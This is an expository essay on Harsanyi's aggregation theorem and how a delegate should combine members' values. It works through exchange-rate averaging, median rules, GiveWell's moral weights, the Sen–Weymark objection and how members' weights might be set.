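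The median also gives consistent rates in either numeraire when the number of members is odd, because inverting the rates reverses their order but leaves the same member in the middle. If we include Cara, whose rate is 1, the rates are 1/4, 1 and 4 in either numeraire, and the median is 1. With only Ana and Ben, there is no middle member, and a delegate who takes the midpoint between their rates is using the ordinary mean again.

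Conitzer, Brill and Freeman (2015), in *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs*, consider how a society could agree on rates such as how many bags of landfill trash are as bad as a gallon of gasoline. They prefer the median to the mean partly because it limits any one voter's influence. If Ana claims a rate of 40 instead of 4, the mean for the three members rises from 1.75 to 13.75 units of knowledge, while the median stays at 1. When two values are compared, the median gives her no reason to exaggerate.

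Neither method accounts for how much the deals matter to each member. If nature and knowledge were trivial to Ana and vital to Ben, the geometric mean of their exchange rates would still be 1. This helps a delegate that cannot make interpersonal comparisons, but it will seem unfair to anyone who thinks such comparisons should count.

### What unanimity allows

With two values and constant rates, a Pareto condition does little to help choose between these methods. If the delegate adopts a rate of 5, which is above both members' rates, it will give up 4.5 units of knowledge for one of nature, although Ana loses 0.5 and Ben loses 17. With a rate below 1/4, it will give up nature for knowledge in some trades that also leave both members worse off.

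Every rate from 1/4 to 4 is safe, because some pair of non-negative weights produces it. If we solve the group-rate formula for the weights, we find

(Ana's weight) / (Ben's weight) = (4R − 1) / (4 − R).

For a rate of 2, for example, Ana's weight must be 3.5 times Ben's. The group's gain from any deal is then a weighted sum of the members' gains, so it is positive whenever both members gain. Ben's weight is zero at a rate of 4, and Ana's weight is zero at a rate of 1/4. Weak Pareto allows these two extremes, but strong Pareto excludes them. In a larger group whose members all want more of both values, weak Pareto likewise allows any rate from the members' lowest to their highest, and strong Pareto excludes the two ends unless all the members have the same rate.

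So exchange rates of 0.47, 1 and 2.125 all respect unanimity, and the theorem gives the delegate no reason to prefer one to another. It does require the group's rate to be constant if the members' rates are, because a weighted sum of linear utilities is linear. A delegate that valued nature more as it grew scarce, when neither Ana nor Ben did, would sometimes go against their unanimous preferences between lotteries.

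The delegate could avoid choosing a rate by accepting only deals that look good at every rate in the range. Brekke points out that a project passes under every set of weights only if it leaves nobody worse off. This rule would in effect give each member a veto, which would again block both the forest and telescope deals.

### Three or more values

Unanimity is more demanding when the community cares about more things. Suppose it also values art. Ana's utility from one unit each of nature, knowledge and art is 4, 1 and 4, and Ben's is 1, 4 and 1. We can write these as the lists (4, 1, 4) and (1, 4, 1). The group's list must then be

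w_Ana × (4, 1, 4) + w_Ben × (1, 4, 1),

with weights that are not negative. Ana and Ben agree that a unit of nature is worth exactly a unit of art, and every list of this form preserves that agreement. The delegate can still choose how much knowledge a unit of nature is worth, but this choice also settles how much knowledge a unit of art is worth. If Ana and Ben cared about ten values, the delegate would have nine exchange rates to set and still only one ratio of weights to choose.

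A delegate that averages the rates for each pair of values separately will usually break this rule. Ana would give up 4 units of knowledge for one of nature and Ben would give up 1/4, so the mean is 2.125. Ana would give up 1/4 of a unit of art for one of knowledge and Ben would give up 4, so the mean is again 2.125. Both would trade nature and art one for one. Now suppose an outsider offers the delegate three trades in a row.

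| Trade | Delegate's view | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give 4 art, get 2 knowledge | Good, since 2 knowledge are worth 4.25 art | −14 | +4 |
| Give 2 knowledge, get 1 nature | Good, since 1 nature is worth 2.125 knowledge | +2 | −7 |
| Give 1 nature, get 1 art | Equally good either way | 0 | 0 |
| All three together | | −12 | −3 |

The delegate started with 4 units of art and ended with 1. Both members are worse off, and the outsider could repeat the offer until the art ran out. If the delegate is indifferent to the last trade, the outsider can add a tiny amount of art to persuade it.

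The cycle arises because the delegate changes its weights between trades. When it averages the rates between nature and knowledge in units of knowledge, it in effect gives Ana four times Ben's weight. When it averages the rates between knowledge and art in units of art, it gives Ben four times Ana's weight. It could avoid the cycle by using one numeraire throughout. In units of knowledge, nature and art would both be worth 2.125, so the delegate would value 4 units of art at 8.5 units of knowledge and refuse to sell them for 2. Its rates would then be consistent, but the choice of knowledge would still be arbitrary and favour Ana.

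The median has a similar problem. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three voters who compare clearing an acre of forest, using a gallon of gasoline, and producing a bag of trash.

| | Gallons as bad as an acre | Bags as bad as a gallon | Bags as bad as an acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Voter 2 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Voter 3 | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| Median | 200 | 2 | 300 |

Each voter's numbers are consistent, since the first two multiply to give the third. But the first two medians multiply to 200 × 2 = 400, while the third median is 300, so the medians are inconsistent.

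In *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs* (2016), Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues look for the consistent set of rates that is closest to the votes. If they measure closeness by the plain difference between two rates, the answer is (200, 1.5, 300). But this measure depends on the units, so measuring forest in square centimetres instead of square metres can change the rate between gasoline and trash, although neither involves forest. Using the difference between the logarithms of the rates avoids this, because a change of units adds the same amount to both logarithms. The logarithmic rule also gives the same result whichever way round the voters state their rates, and it picks the median when there are only two activities and an odd number of voters. In the forest example, several answers tie under this rule, including (200, 1.5, 300) and (200, 2, 400).

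Consistent rates can still go against a unanimous preference, and the logarithmic rule can produce such rates with four values. Suppose a community of three cares about nature, knowledge, art and leisure. Each member has a different favourite among the first three and gets a utility of 4 from a unit of it, but only 1 from a unit of anything else. For every pair of values, the median of the three members' rates is 1. These medians are consistent, so the logarithmic rule sets every rate to 1. The delegate will then give up one unit each of nature, knowledge and art for 4 units of leisure, since it counts this as losing 3 and gaining 4, even though every member loses a utility of 6 and gains only 4.

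The geometric mean also gives consistent rates, but it can violate unanimity with as few as three values. Suppose Ana's list for nature, knowledge and art is (4, 1, 1) and Ben's is (1, 4, 1). The geometric means make nature and knowledge each worth 2 units of art, so the delegate will give up one unit of each for 4.5 units of art. Ana and Ben both value what they give up at 5, so both lose 0.5. Each of the delegate's rates lies between Ana's and Ben's, which is enough to guarantee unanimity with two values, but with three the rates must all come from the same set of weights.

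### When the rates change

Ana's and Ben's rates have been constant so far. Suppose Ben instead values each extra unit of knowledge less as he gets more, so his utility is N + 40√K. An extra unit of knowledge is then worth about 20/√K to him. Ana's utility is still 4N + K, and both members have a weight of 1.

| Units of knowledge the community has | Ana's rate | Ben's rate | Ana's share in the average | Group's rate |
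|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1 |
| 100 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1.67 |
| 400 | 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 2.5 |

The group's rate rises partly because Ben's own rate rises and partly because an extra unit of knowledge matters less and less to him, which reduces his share in the average. If the delegate kept the original shares of one fifth and four fifths, it would use a rate of 1.6 at 400 units of knowledge instead of 2.5. The weights on the members' utilities stay the same, but the delegate has to recalculate the resulting shares at each point.

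A delegate that calculates a rate once and keeps using it may eventually act against both members' preferences. With 900 units of knowledge, Ben's rate is 1.5 and Ana's is still 4, so both would give up 1.25 units of knowledge for one of nature, but a delegate still using a rate of 1 would refuse the trade.

Even an up-to-date rate is accurate only for small deals. Brekke assumes marginal changes, which are too small to affect the rates, when he derives his weighted sum of people's willingness to pay. For a large deal, the delegate should compare the group's total utility before and after. To do that, it needs to know the members' whole utility functions and whether the curve in Ben's utility reflects how much he values knowledge or only his caution about gambles.

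### How GiveWell combines moral weights

GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, has to set exchange rates like these to compare programs that save lives with programs that raise incomes. It uses numbers it calls moral weights, measured in units of the value of doubling one person's consumption for one year.

GiveWell (2020) reports that, before changing its method, for several years it invited all its staff to set their own moral weights. It calculated each program's cost-effectiveness under each person's weights and used the median result. It came to see drawbacks in this method: the staff were few, the results could swing when people joined or left, and the staff had limited insight into the lives of the people the programs help. Founders Pledge also used to rely on its staff members' weights, according to its *Our approach to moral weights*.

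Taking the median of the results is safer than taking the median of each exchange rate, because if everyone's weights favour one program over another, the median result will too. But it can still leave everyone worse off when an organisation makes several grants and judges each one separately. Suppose the three people with different favourites among nature, knowledge and art have three grants, each of which can buy either one unit of a favourite or 1.5 units of leisure. The median result is 1 for each favourite and 1.5 for leisure, so all three grants go to leisure and everyone gets a utility of 4.5. One grant for each favourite would have given everyone 6.

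In 2019, GiveWell funded the research organisation IDinsight to survey about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. The respondents put a higher value on saving lives than GiveWell's staff had. The median staff member had valued saving a child under five at 50 times a year of doubled consumption, and GiveWell raised the multiple to 100 after the survey.

For its 2020 weights, GiveWell combined three sources on how the value of preventing a death depends on age:

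- 60 percent came from a survey of about 70 of its largest donors.
- 30 percent came from the years of life lost at each age, which also stood in for the IDinsight survey because GiveWell found the survey's own age results too jagged to use.
- 10 percent came from one staff member's 2018 weights, which were near the staff median.

GiveWell arrived at values of 116.9 for preventing the death of a child under five from malaria and 83.1 for preventing the death of someone older. It scaled these so that their average stayed at 100, because it had no new evidence on how to compare lives with consumption. It has since revised the numbers and now lists 134 for saving a five-year-old.

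Using a single list of values protects GiveWell from the kind of cycle in which Ana and Ben lost their art. But the percentages are shares in an average, like Ana's one fifth, and they have a definite effect only once the three sources are in common units, which requires choosing a scale. If GiveWell had scaled the sources to agree on the value of saving a newborn, the same 60, 30 and 10 percent would generally have produced different values than if it had scaled them to agree on the value of saving a forty-year-old.

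GiveWell admits in *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* that its approach to setting exchange rates lacks a fully clear rationale and that many people, including some of its staff, would choose very different values. It offers donors a tool for entering their own weights. In 2020 it also considered setting aside some money for grants that look good under other reasonable weights, which would mean not applying the same rates to every grant.

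Some people reject the exchange altogether. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* covers surveys from 2025 in which about a quarter of the respondents in Kenya said that no number of extra cash recipients would persuade them to choose a cash program over one that saved one more child. IDinsight could not tell whether this was a deep moral conviction or a refusal to engage with the question.

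If we take these answers literally, the number of cash recipients that equals one life is infinite for these respondents, and so is the sample mean. If we instead ask how many lives equal one cash recipient, their answer is zero and the mean is finite. The median is less sensitive because these respondents are a minority. A weighted sum can also include them, as long as their preferences satisfy the four axioms. Someone who gives no value to extra cash has b = 0 in the group-rate formula, so they add only to the numerator. If Ana cared only about nature, with a utility of 4N, equal weights would give the group a rate of 5/4. If her weight were ten times Ben's, the rate would be 41/4.

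## What the utility numbers measure: the objection of Sen and Weymark

The weighted sum adds VNM utilities, which a delegate learns by asking its members about gambles. The economist Amartya Sen doubted that such numbers measure how much anything matters to a person. If they don't, the total may not measure how much the members have at stake.

### Sen's objection

The four axioms guarantee only that Ana's VNM utility has a higher average for the lotteries she prefers. Some improvements are four times as large as others on that scale, but nobody has asked her whether they matter four times as much, and she might say they don't.

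Suppose there is a fact about how much each outcome matters to Ana, and 4N + K measures it. She could still be cautious about gambles and rank them by the average of √(4N + K). The square root is then her VNM utility. It ranks outcomes in the same order as 4N + K, but it doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another.

| Step | Size on the scale 4N + K | Size on the square-root scale |
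|---|---|---|
| From nothing to ten units of nature | 40 | 6.32 |
| From there to ten units of each value | 10 | 0.75 |

The first step is four times as large as the second on one scale and more than eight times as large on the other. Ana's choices between gambles reveal only the square-root scale.

Sen accepted the theorem's mathematics. In *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976), which Greaves quotes, he called it obvious that the group's VNM utility is a linear combination of its members' VNM utilities. But he saw "no obligation" to use those numbers whenever we discuss welfare. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) collects his later remarks. In a 1977 reply to Harsanyi, Sen wrote that the theorem yields only linearity, not utilitarianism. In 1986 he added that it has no independent concept of individual utilities that could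 be summed to give social welfare. Sen also doubted that a group must satisfy independence, but his objection to the utility numbers grants all the theorem's premises.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show why the difference between VNM utility and well-being matters for ethics. Two people might each have five units of well-being, or the first might have ten and the second none. A utilitarian finds these outcomes equally good. If each person's VNM utility is the square root of their well-being, the utilities add up to 4.47 in the equal outcome and 3.16 in the unequal one. Ranking outcomes by this sum is a form of prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with both views, although he presented it as an argument for utilitarianism.

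To complete his argument, Harsanyi would need what Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, which ranks prospects for a person by the person's expected well-being. It implies that a moderate level of well-being for certain is exactly as good for someone as an even chance of double that level or nothing. Few people find this plausible at first sight.

Harsanyi replied in 1977 that Sen was proposing a "camouflage operation". If people and societies satisfy the axioms, Harsanyi argued, we should always choose the policy with the highest weighted sum of VNM utilities, and Sen would have us do this while refusing to call it utilitarianism. Harsanyi is right that the name makes no difference to a delegate that has already fixed its weights, since it will accept and refuse the same deals either way. But the delegate also needs a reason for its weights, and "everyone's stakes count equally" justifies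 equal weights only if the utility numbers measure stakes.

### Weymark's version

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, Weymark (1991) made a related point about the form of the group's utility. In the original example, Ana's VNM utility is 4N + K and Ben's is N + 4K. If an outcome gives Ana 9 and Ben 16, the group's utility with weights of 1 is 25. We can also replace all three utilities with their square roots. For a lottery, we take the square root of its average VNM utility, so the new numbers rank every lottery as the old ones did.

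| Description | Ana | Ben | Group | How to get the group's number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNM utilities | 9 | 16 | 25 | Add |
| Square roots | 3 | 4 | 5 | Square, add, then take the square root |

Nobody's preferences have changed, and the group makes the same choices as before, but its utility is no longer the sum of the individual numbers. Adding the new numbers can rank outcomes wrongly. The group prefers an outcome that gives Ana 6 and Ben 20 to one that gives them 9 and 16, because the VNM totals are 26 and 25. But the square roots of 6 and 20 add up to about 6.92, which is less than 3 + 4 = 7.

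Fleurbaey and Mongin write this as a general formula. Suppose a function φᵢ turns member i's VNM utility into a new number vᵢ, and φ turns the group's into v. If φᵢ⁻¹ is the function that reverses φᵢ, then, with weights and a constant as in the theorem,

v = φ(a₁φ₁⁻¹(v₁) + … + aₙφₙ⁻¹(vₙ) + b).

The theorem's weighted sum is the special case in which nobody's utility numbers have been transformed. Weymark concluded that whether the group's formula is linear has no significance, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

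This point alone is harmless to a delegate, which could use the square roots of the utility numbers, square them before adding, and make all the same decisions. Sen's point is more troubling because it concerns people whose attitudes to gambles actually differ from what matters to them.

### How Ana's caution changes the group's rate

Now let Ana herself be cautious, so that √(4N + K) is her VNM utility. Ben's is still N + 4K. Suppose the community has five units of each value. Then 4N + K is 25, and Ana's utility is 5. One more unit of nature raises it at a rate of 0.4, and one more unit of knowledge at a rate of 0.1, so she would still give up 4 units of knowledge for one of nature. With weights of 1, the group's rate is

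(0.4 + 1) / (0.1 + 4) = 1.4 / 4.1, or about 0.34.

Before Ana became cautious, the group was willing to give up as much as one unit of knowledge for one unit of nature. Suppose an outsider offers a unit of nature for half a unit of knowledge. The group would have accepted this trade before but would now refuse it, even though the trade involves no gamble and Ana and Ben both judge it exactly as they did before.

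Part of this fall comes only from a change of units. At this point the square root rises a tenth as fast as 4N + K, so giving Ana a weight of 10 brings the group's rate back to 1 here, but not at other points.

| Units of each value the community has | Group's rate if Ana's utility is 4N + K | With the square root and a weight of 1 | With the square root and a weight of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1 | 0.43 | 1.5 |
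| 5 | 1 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Ana's own rate is 4 in every row, and Ben's is 1/4. Ana's utility flattens as the community gets more of what she values, so her influence on the group's rate shrinks, and no fixed weight can keep that rate constant.

### What Ana gets in return

There is an argument for this, although it looks unfair to Ana. Suppose a community has nothing, and a donor will give it some number of units in any mix of nature (N) and knowledge (K). The delegate gives Ana a weight of 10 and Ben a weight of 1, so it maximises 10√(4N + K) + N + 4K.

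| Units from the donor | Delegate's choice | Ana's 4N + K | Ben's N + 4K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 nature, 1 knowledge | 25 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 nature, 5 knowledge | 25 | 25 |
| 13 | 4 nature, 9 knowledge | 25 | 40 |

Ana gets the same in every row, while Ben gains and loses with the size of the gift. If the donor tosses a coin between 7 and 13 units, this plan insures Ana against the result. If the delegate had instead promised to split any gift evenly between the two values, Ana would have received either 17.5 or 32.5, depending on the toss. Her average utility would have been 4.94 instead of 5, while Ben's is 25 under either plan. Ana prefers the plan that insures her and Ben is indifferent, so strong Pareto requires the group to prefer it too.

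But suppose the donor sends 13 units without any coin toss. The delegate still chooses 4 units of nature and 9 of knowledge, leaving Ana at 25 and Ben at 40, whereas an even split would have given them 32.5 each. Ana can complain that she gets less because of insurance against a risk nobody faced. The delegate can't make an exception for her, because independence requires it to use 13 units the same way whether or not it might have received 7. Someone who sympathises with Ana has a reason to doubt independence for groups, or the Pareto condition for gambles.

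The delegate might try to avoid the problem by ignoring her caution and using 4N + K as her utility. The group utility would then be 5N + 5K, and the delegate would be indifferent between the three outcomes below, since each contains ten units in total.

| Nature | Knowledge | Ana's 4N + K | Ana's VNM utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 34 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| 8⅔ | 1⅓ | 36 | 6 | 14 |

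An outsider now offers a choice between a guaranteed 5.1 units of nature and 4.8 of knowledge, and a coin toss between the first and third outcomes. The delegate values the guaranteed option at 49.5 and the toss at 50, so it takes the toss. But the guaranteed option gives Ana a VNM utility of about 5.02 and Ben 24.3, while the toss gives them averages of 5 and 24, so both members prefer the guaranteed option. A delegate that satisfies the theorem's premises therefore has to let Ana's caution affect its trade-offs, including those that involve no risk.

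### Broome and Risse on mixing lotteries

Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse thought that Sen and Weymark's description of expected-utility theory was incomplete. Sen and Weymark treat it as a theory about rankings, and any numbers that preserve the order represent a ranking equally well. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory also includes an operation that mixes two lotteries in given proportions.

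Measuring length shows why an operation might help. If we could only compare rods to see which was longer, we could use any numbering that gave longer rods larger numbers. But we can also lay rods end to end. If we require the joined rod's number to be the sum of the numbers for its parts, only scales such as metres and feet remain. Similarly, if we require the number for a mixture of two lotteries to be the average of their numbers, weighted by their proportions in the mixture, only VNM utilities remain.

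Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, grants that this is a real feature of the theory and that he and Sen ignored it. But he finds that the objection extends to the fuller description. A small example suggests how. Suppose Ana's VNM utilities for two outcomes are 1 and 49, so an even chance of either has utility 25. The square roots of these utilities are 1, 7 and 5. We can always calculate the third number from the first two by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root, even though 5 isn't halfway between 1 and 7. The square roots therefore represent mixtures too, but the arithmetic is less convenient.

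The same is true of length, which we could measure with numbers that multiply when we join two rods. Nobody objects to choosing the simpler scale, because no question of fairness depends on it. But a delegate that adds different people's numbers needs a better reason than simplicity for its choice of scale, and Weymark argues that the mixing operation doesn't provide a normatively compelling one.

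According to Weymark, another of Broome's proposals relies on the axioms and also on strength of preference, meaning judgements about changes, such as Ana's view that one improvement is larger than another. Fleurbaey and Mongin set out how such judgements could close the gap. We would assume that Ana prefers a toss between outcomes x and y to a toss between z and w exactly when x is better than z by more than w is better than y. Her VNM utility would then have to measure the size of improvements.

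The cautious Ana doesn't satisfy this assumption. On the scale 4N + K, the step from 25 to 36 is larger than the step from 16 to 25, so she ought to prefer a toss between 16 and 36 to a certain 25. But she is indifferent, because her VNM utility averages 5 in both cases. Fleurbaey and Mongin reject this route because the assumption states almost directly what Sen wanted Harsanyi to prove, and because most economists don't recognise strength of preference as something that choices reveal.

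### Fleurbaey and Mongin's theorem

Their own answer to Sen's complaint that the theorem lacks an independent concept of utility is to supply one and see what follows. They imagine a classical utilitarian who knows nothing about lotteries. This observer has a number for each member's welfare in each sure outcome, on a common scale, and ranks the outcomes by the total. Each member's welfare numbers and VNM utilities rank sure outcomes in the same order, but may differ in how much better one outcome is than another.

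The crucial assumption, which they label H, is that the utilitarian's ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies the four axioms and Pareto indifference. They then argue as follows.

1. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking maximises a weighted sum of the members' VNM utilities.
2. For sure outcomes, it also has to agree with the sum of their welfare numbers.
3. So some increasing function of the total welfare equals a sum of separate functions, one for each member's welfare.
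4. If the members' welfare can vary independently and without jumps, this is possible only when all these functions are straight lines.

Each member's VNM utility is therefore their welfare number, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. So any other group that satisfies Harsanyi's premises must maximise a weighted sum of its members' welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin leave open whether the weights are equal.

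We can check the fourth step with the three outcomes that each contain ten units. Suppose Ana's welfare is 4N + K and Ben's is N + 4K. Ana's VNM utility is the square root of her welfare, while Ben's equals his welfare. The utilitarian finds all three outcomes equally good, since total welfare is 50 in each. Moving from the first to the second raises Ana's VNM utility by 1 and lowers Ben's by 9, so her weight must be 9 times his. Moving from the second to the third raises hers by 1 and lowers his by 11, so her weight must be 11 times his. No pair of weights satisfies both requirements.

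The result is an advance because no single assumption contains the conclusion. But the example also shows that H is a strong assumption, since a utilitarian can satisfy it only if the members happen to be neutral about risks to their own welfare. If Ana is cautious, H is false, and the utilitarian must give up the simple total, the axioms or Pareto indifference. Fleurbaey and Mongin think that the only serious way to escape their conclusion is to find the axioms or the Pareto condition unappealing for a group. Sen could answer that people's attitudes to risk are a matter of fact, and that a principle of social ethics can't make Ana less cautious. The theorem establishes that when members are cautious about welfare, a delegate can't satisfy Harsanyi's premises and also maximise total welfare.

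### Greaves on the meaning of "well-being"

All of this assumes that there is a scale of welfare that VNM utility may or may not match. Greaves denies that the word "well-being" picked out a single such scale, at least before decision theory. People could say which of two lives was better for someone, and they shared some rough judgements about amounts, for example that a hundred dollars does more for someone who can barely afford food than for someone who is comfortable. Many different scales fit these judgements.

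She draws an analogy with a team storing cube-shaped packages. One member asks whether a package twice as big as another needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the area of a face or twice the volume. People ordinarily talk about bigger and smaller packages without settling which of these they mean, so the sensible response is to choose a meaning and then answer the question. On her account, Harsanyi did this for "well-being" by choosing the VNM scale, and then showed that, given the premises of his theorem, a weighted form of utilitarianism is true.

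Greaves also explains why Harsanyi and Sen talked past each other. Harsanyi seems to have wanted a way to measure any quantity he was asked to discuss. Sen was content to rely on introspection, and a speaker in a dialogue he imagined says that welfare numbers reflect "my views of the welfare levels and gaps". Greaves thinks Harsanyi's standard is too strict, because the word "mass" has a meaning even though physicists can't define it by a measurement that uses no other theoretical terms. She thinks Sen's is too lax, because someone could claim to know by introspection whether the prime minister's house is "blorg", a word Greaves made up to mean nothing in particular.

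She chooses the VNM scale because it comes from judgements about which risks are worth taking, so it has some connection with how important a change is. A scale based on physical facts, such as a count of the distinguishable states of pleasure between two conditions, might have no such connection. Her conclusion about the word's meaning is tentative. If she is right, Fleurbaey and Mongin's welfare numbers are uninterpreted mathematics, because nobody has identified the quantity they stand for.

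Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, though, describe several other ways to build a scale. One is to measure every outcome in a single good. We could ask Ana how much nature, with no knowledge, would be as good to her as a given outcome. Her answer would always be N + K/4, which is 4N + K in different units. The method gives this scale even when her VNM utility is the square root. But it assumes that every extra unit of nature matters equally to her. Each one may matter less than the last, in which case the square root reflects this rather than caution.

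The most direct method is to ask Ana to compare changes, for example whether going from five to ten units of nature is as large an improvement as going from none to five. If she answers such questions readily and consistently, there is a scale of what matters to her that doesn't depend on her choices between gambles, and Greaves's reply is weak in her case. If she can't make sense of the questions, the reply is strong, and the VNM scale may be the best one available.

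Even then, choosing a scale doesn't make a rule fair. A shipping firm that charges in proportion to size can make its rule definite by choosing side length or volume as the measure, but a customer who agreed that paying by size was fair may have had the other measure in mind. Similarly, someone may agree that equal stakes deserve equal weight, then object on learning that a person's "stake" depends on how willing they are to gamble.

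### Members who care about the world

The debate is mostly about well-being, because its participants want to know whether Harsanyi justified utilitarianism. But Ana's and Ben's utilities concern nature and knowledge. Ana may want a forest preserved that she will never visit, and losing it might not make her own life any worse. Greaves notes that the preferences in Harsanyi's theorem rank what is good for each person only if we assume that a person's good consists in getting what they prefer. Without that assumption, the delegate isn't maximising a sum of well-being, however we define the word.

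This doesn't affect the theorem, because its proof doesn't involve well-being. The group's utility is still a weighted sum, and cautious Ana's square-root utility function is one of its terms.

The objection undermines an attractive defence of equal weights, which is that a delegate treats equal stakes equally by giving Ana's and Ben's utilities a weight of 1 each. This defence was already doubtful because preferences don't supply a common unit, and the objection adds that the difficulty would remain even if someone found one. Suppose we knew that a point of Ana's score, 4N + K, and a point of Ben's, N + 4K, stood for equally important changes in the world. An impartial delegate should then be indifferent between two outcomes that differ only in which member has which score. Nine units of nature and four of knowledge give Ana 40 and Ben 25, and the reverse amounts give Ana 25 and Ben 40.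 If Ana's utility is the square root of her score and Ben's utility equals his, the delegate must give Ana about 11.3 times Ben's weight to be indifferent between these outcomes. To be indifferent between eight units of nature with two of knowledge and the reverse, it must give her about 9.8 times his weight, so no fixed pair of weights works in both cases.

So no pair of weights passes this test everywhere. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude more generally that, given the rest of the theorem, this kind of impartiality would require everyone to have the same attitude to risk, which they find incredible.

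Some of the proposed scales also wouldn't help a community like this one. Counting the smallest noticeable differences in Ana's pleasure, or measuring her brain activity, wouldn't show how much a distant forest matters by her own standards. The delegate can still ask her to compare changes, and her answers may show that her square root reflects caution. The delegate could then give her a weight of 10, so that when she is at 25, a small gain on her 4N + K scale counts as much as an equal gain on Ben's scale. Her gains would count for more than his below 25 and for less above it.

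## Where the members' weights come from

We have assumed weights for Ana and Ben in every example so far. Harsanyi's theorem can't supply them, because the group's preferences are among its inputs. When the delegate valued ten units of nature at 60 and ten of knowledge at 90, we could infer that it gave Ana a weight of 1 and Ben a weight of 2. If it had chosen 90 and 60 instead, the weights would have been 2 and 1. The theorem holds in both cases and gives no reason to prefer either set of weights.

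A member's weight depends on the unit of their utility, so it is also easy to make the weights equal without changing anyone's influence. A delegate that gives Ben twice Ana's weight can rewrite Ben's utility as 2N + 8K. Both weights are then 1, and Ben has as much influence as before.

Mongin rejects this way of getting equal weights from a single set of preferences. He also rejects the main alternative, requiring the group's formula to stay the same when members swap utilities. The theorem derives the formula for one set of preferences, so it implies nothing about the formula for a group in which Ana and Ben have swapped preferences.

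### Sen's demand

In 1986, Sen asked for an argument in which the weights are "determined independently of the utility functions to be aggregated". To illustrate his worry, suppose the delegate gives double weight to whichever member cares more about art, and has to choose between one unit of nature and one of knowledge. While Ana cares more about art, nature scores 2 × 4 + 1 = 9 and knowledge scores 2 × 1 + 4 = 6. If she loses interest in art and Ben takes it up, nature scores 6 and knowledge scores 9. The delegate reverses its choice, although neither member has changed their mind about nature or knowledge. It still satisfies Harsanyi's premises, because it maximises a weighted sum both times.

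Mongin responded in 1994 by considering many sets of preferences at once. He imagined a rule that takes any list of VNM utility functions, one for each member, and produces a group ranking of lotteries. The ranking must satisfy the four axioms and Pareto indifference. He added independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the group's ranking of two lotteries to depend only on the members' utilities for those two. This condition excludes the delegate that checks who likes art. Mongin proved that, with at least three possible outcomes, the rule must use the same weights for every list of utility functions. These weights are unique up to multiplying all of them by the same positive number.

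The main step is to show that the group's ranking depends only on the members' utilities. Suppose a forest has a utility of 4 for Ana and 1 for Ben, and an archive has a utility of 1 for Ana and 4 for Ben. Under another set of preferences, a museum has the same utilities as the forest, and a reservoir has the same utilities as the archive. We can construct a third set of preferences in which all four options have these utilities. Under this third set, both members are indifferent between the forest and the museum, so the group is too, and the same goes for the archive and the reservoir. The group must therefore rank the museum against the reservoir as it ranks the forest against the archive. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, these rankings also hold under the two original sets of preferences. So the group has a single ranking of lists of utilities, and the four axioms imply that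 a single weighted sum represents it.

This meets Sen's demand, but the rule starts from utility numbers, including their units. If Ana's utility becomes 40N + 10K, the rule treats this as a new list and gives her ten times the influence. We could forbid this by requiring the group's ranking to stay the same whatever units the members use. Mongin shows that, if we also require strong Pareto, one member must be a dictator whose strict preferences the group always follows. With equal weights, the trade of 2 units of knowledge for one of nature had a total of −5 on one scale and +13 on another, which suggests why. As long as two members have positive weights, some change of units will reverse some decision.

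The members' weights are equal if swapping utilities between members never changes the group's ranking, a condition called anonymity. D'Aspremont and Mongin reach the same result while keeping the members' preferences fixed and varying only the numbers that represent them. But the delegate still has to choose the units for each member's utility, because the equal weights apply to whatever numbers it starts with.

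Critics have also complained that the theorem assumes interpersonal comparisons in its premises. Broome traced them to the completeness of the group's preferences, because a delegate that can rank any two options can rank one that helps Ana and hurts Ben against one that does the reverse. Mongin accepts that the premises conceal a comparison but doubts that completeness alone is responsible, since transitivity and the use of utility numbers also contribute. In his view, the premises assume only that some comparison is possible, and the theorem adds that it must take the form of a weighted sum. The delegate must still decide how much each member's utility should count.

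### Comparing what matters to different people

The most direct way to set the weights is to judge how much a change matters to one member compared with another. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), which covers systems that make decisions for many agents, also treats these interpersonal comparisons as entering Harsanyi's sum through the weights.

With two members, the delegate needs only one judgement to set their relative weights. Suppose the delegate concludes that losing ten units of nature would matter half as much to Ana as losing ten units of knowledge would matter to Ben. Each loss is 40 points on that member's scale, so Ana's weight must be half of Ben's, which makes the group's rate 2/3. Each further member requires one more comparison. This assumes that the delegate can make such judgements and that the members would accept them. Harsanyi argued in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic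 Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that the amount of factual information available determines whether the weights have an objective basis or depend on value judgements.

A more systematic method is to choose a reference bundle of goods and assume that it matters equally to everyone. Each member's weight is then 1 divided by the utility they get from the bundle. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) traces the indeterminacy of Harsanyi's weights to the many bundles we could choose. A bundle of one unit of each value gives Ana and Ben 5 points each, so their weights are equal and the group's rate is 1. A bundle of two units of nature and one of knowledge gives Ana 9 points and Ben 6. Ana's weight falls to two thirds of Ben's because she gets more from the added nature, and the group's rate falls to 11/14, or about 0.79.

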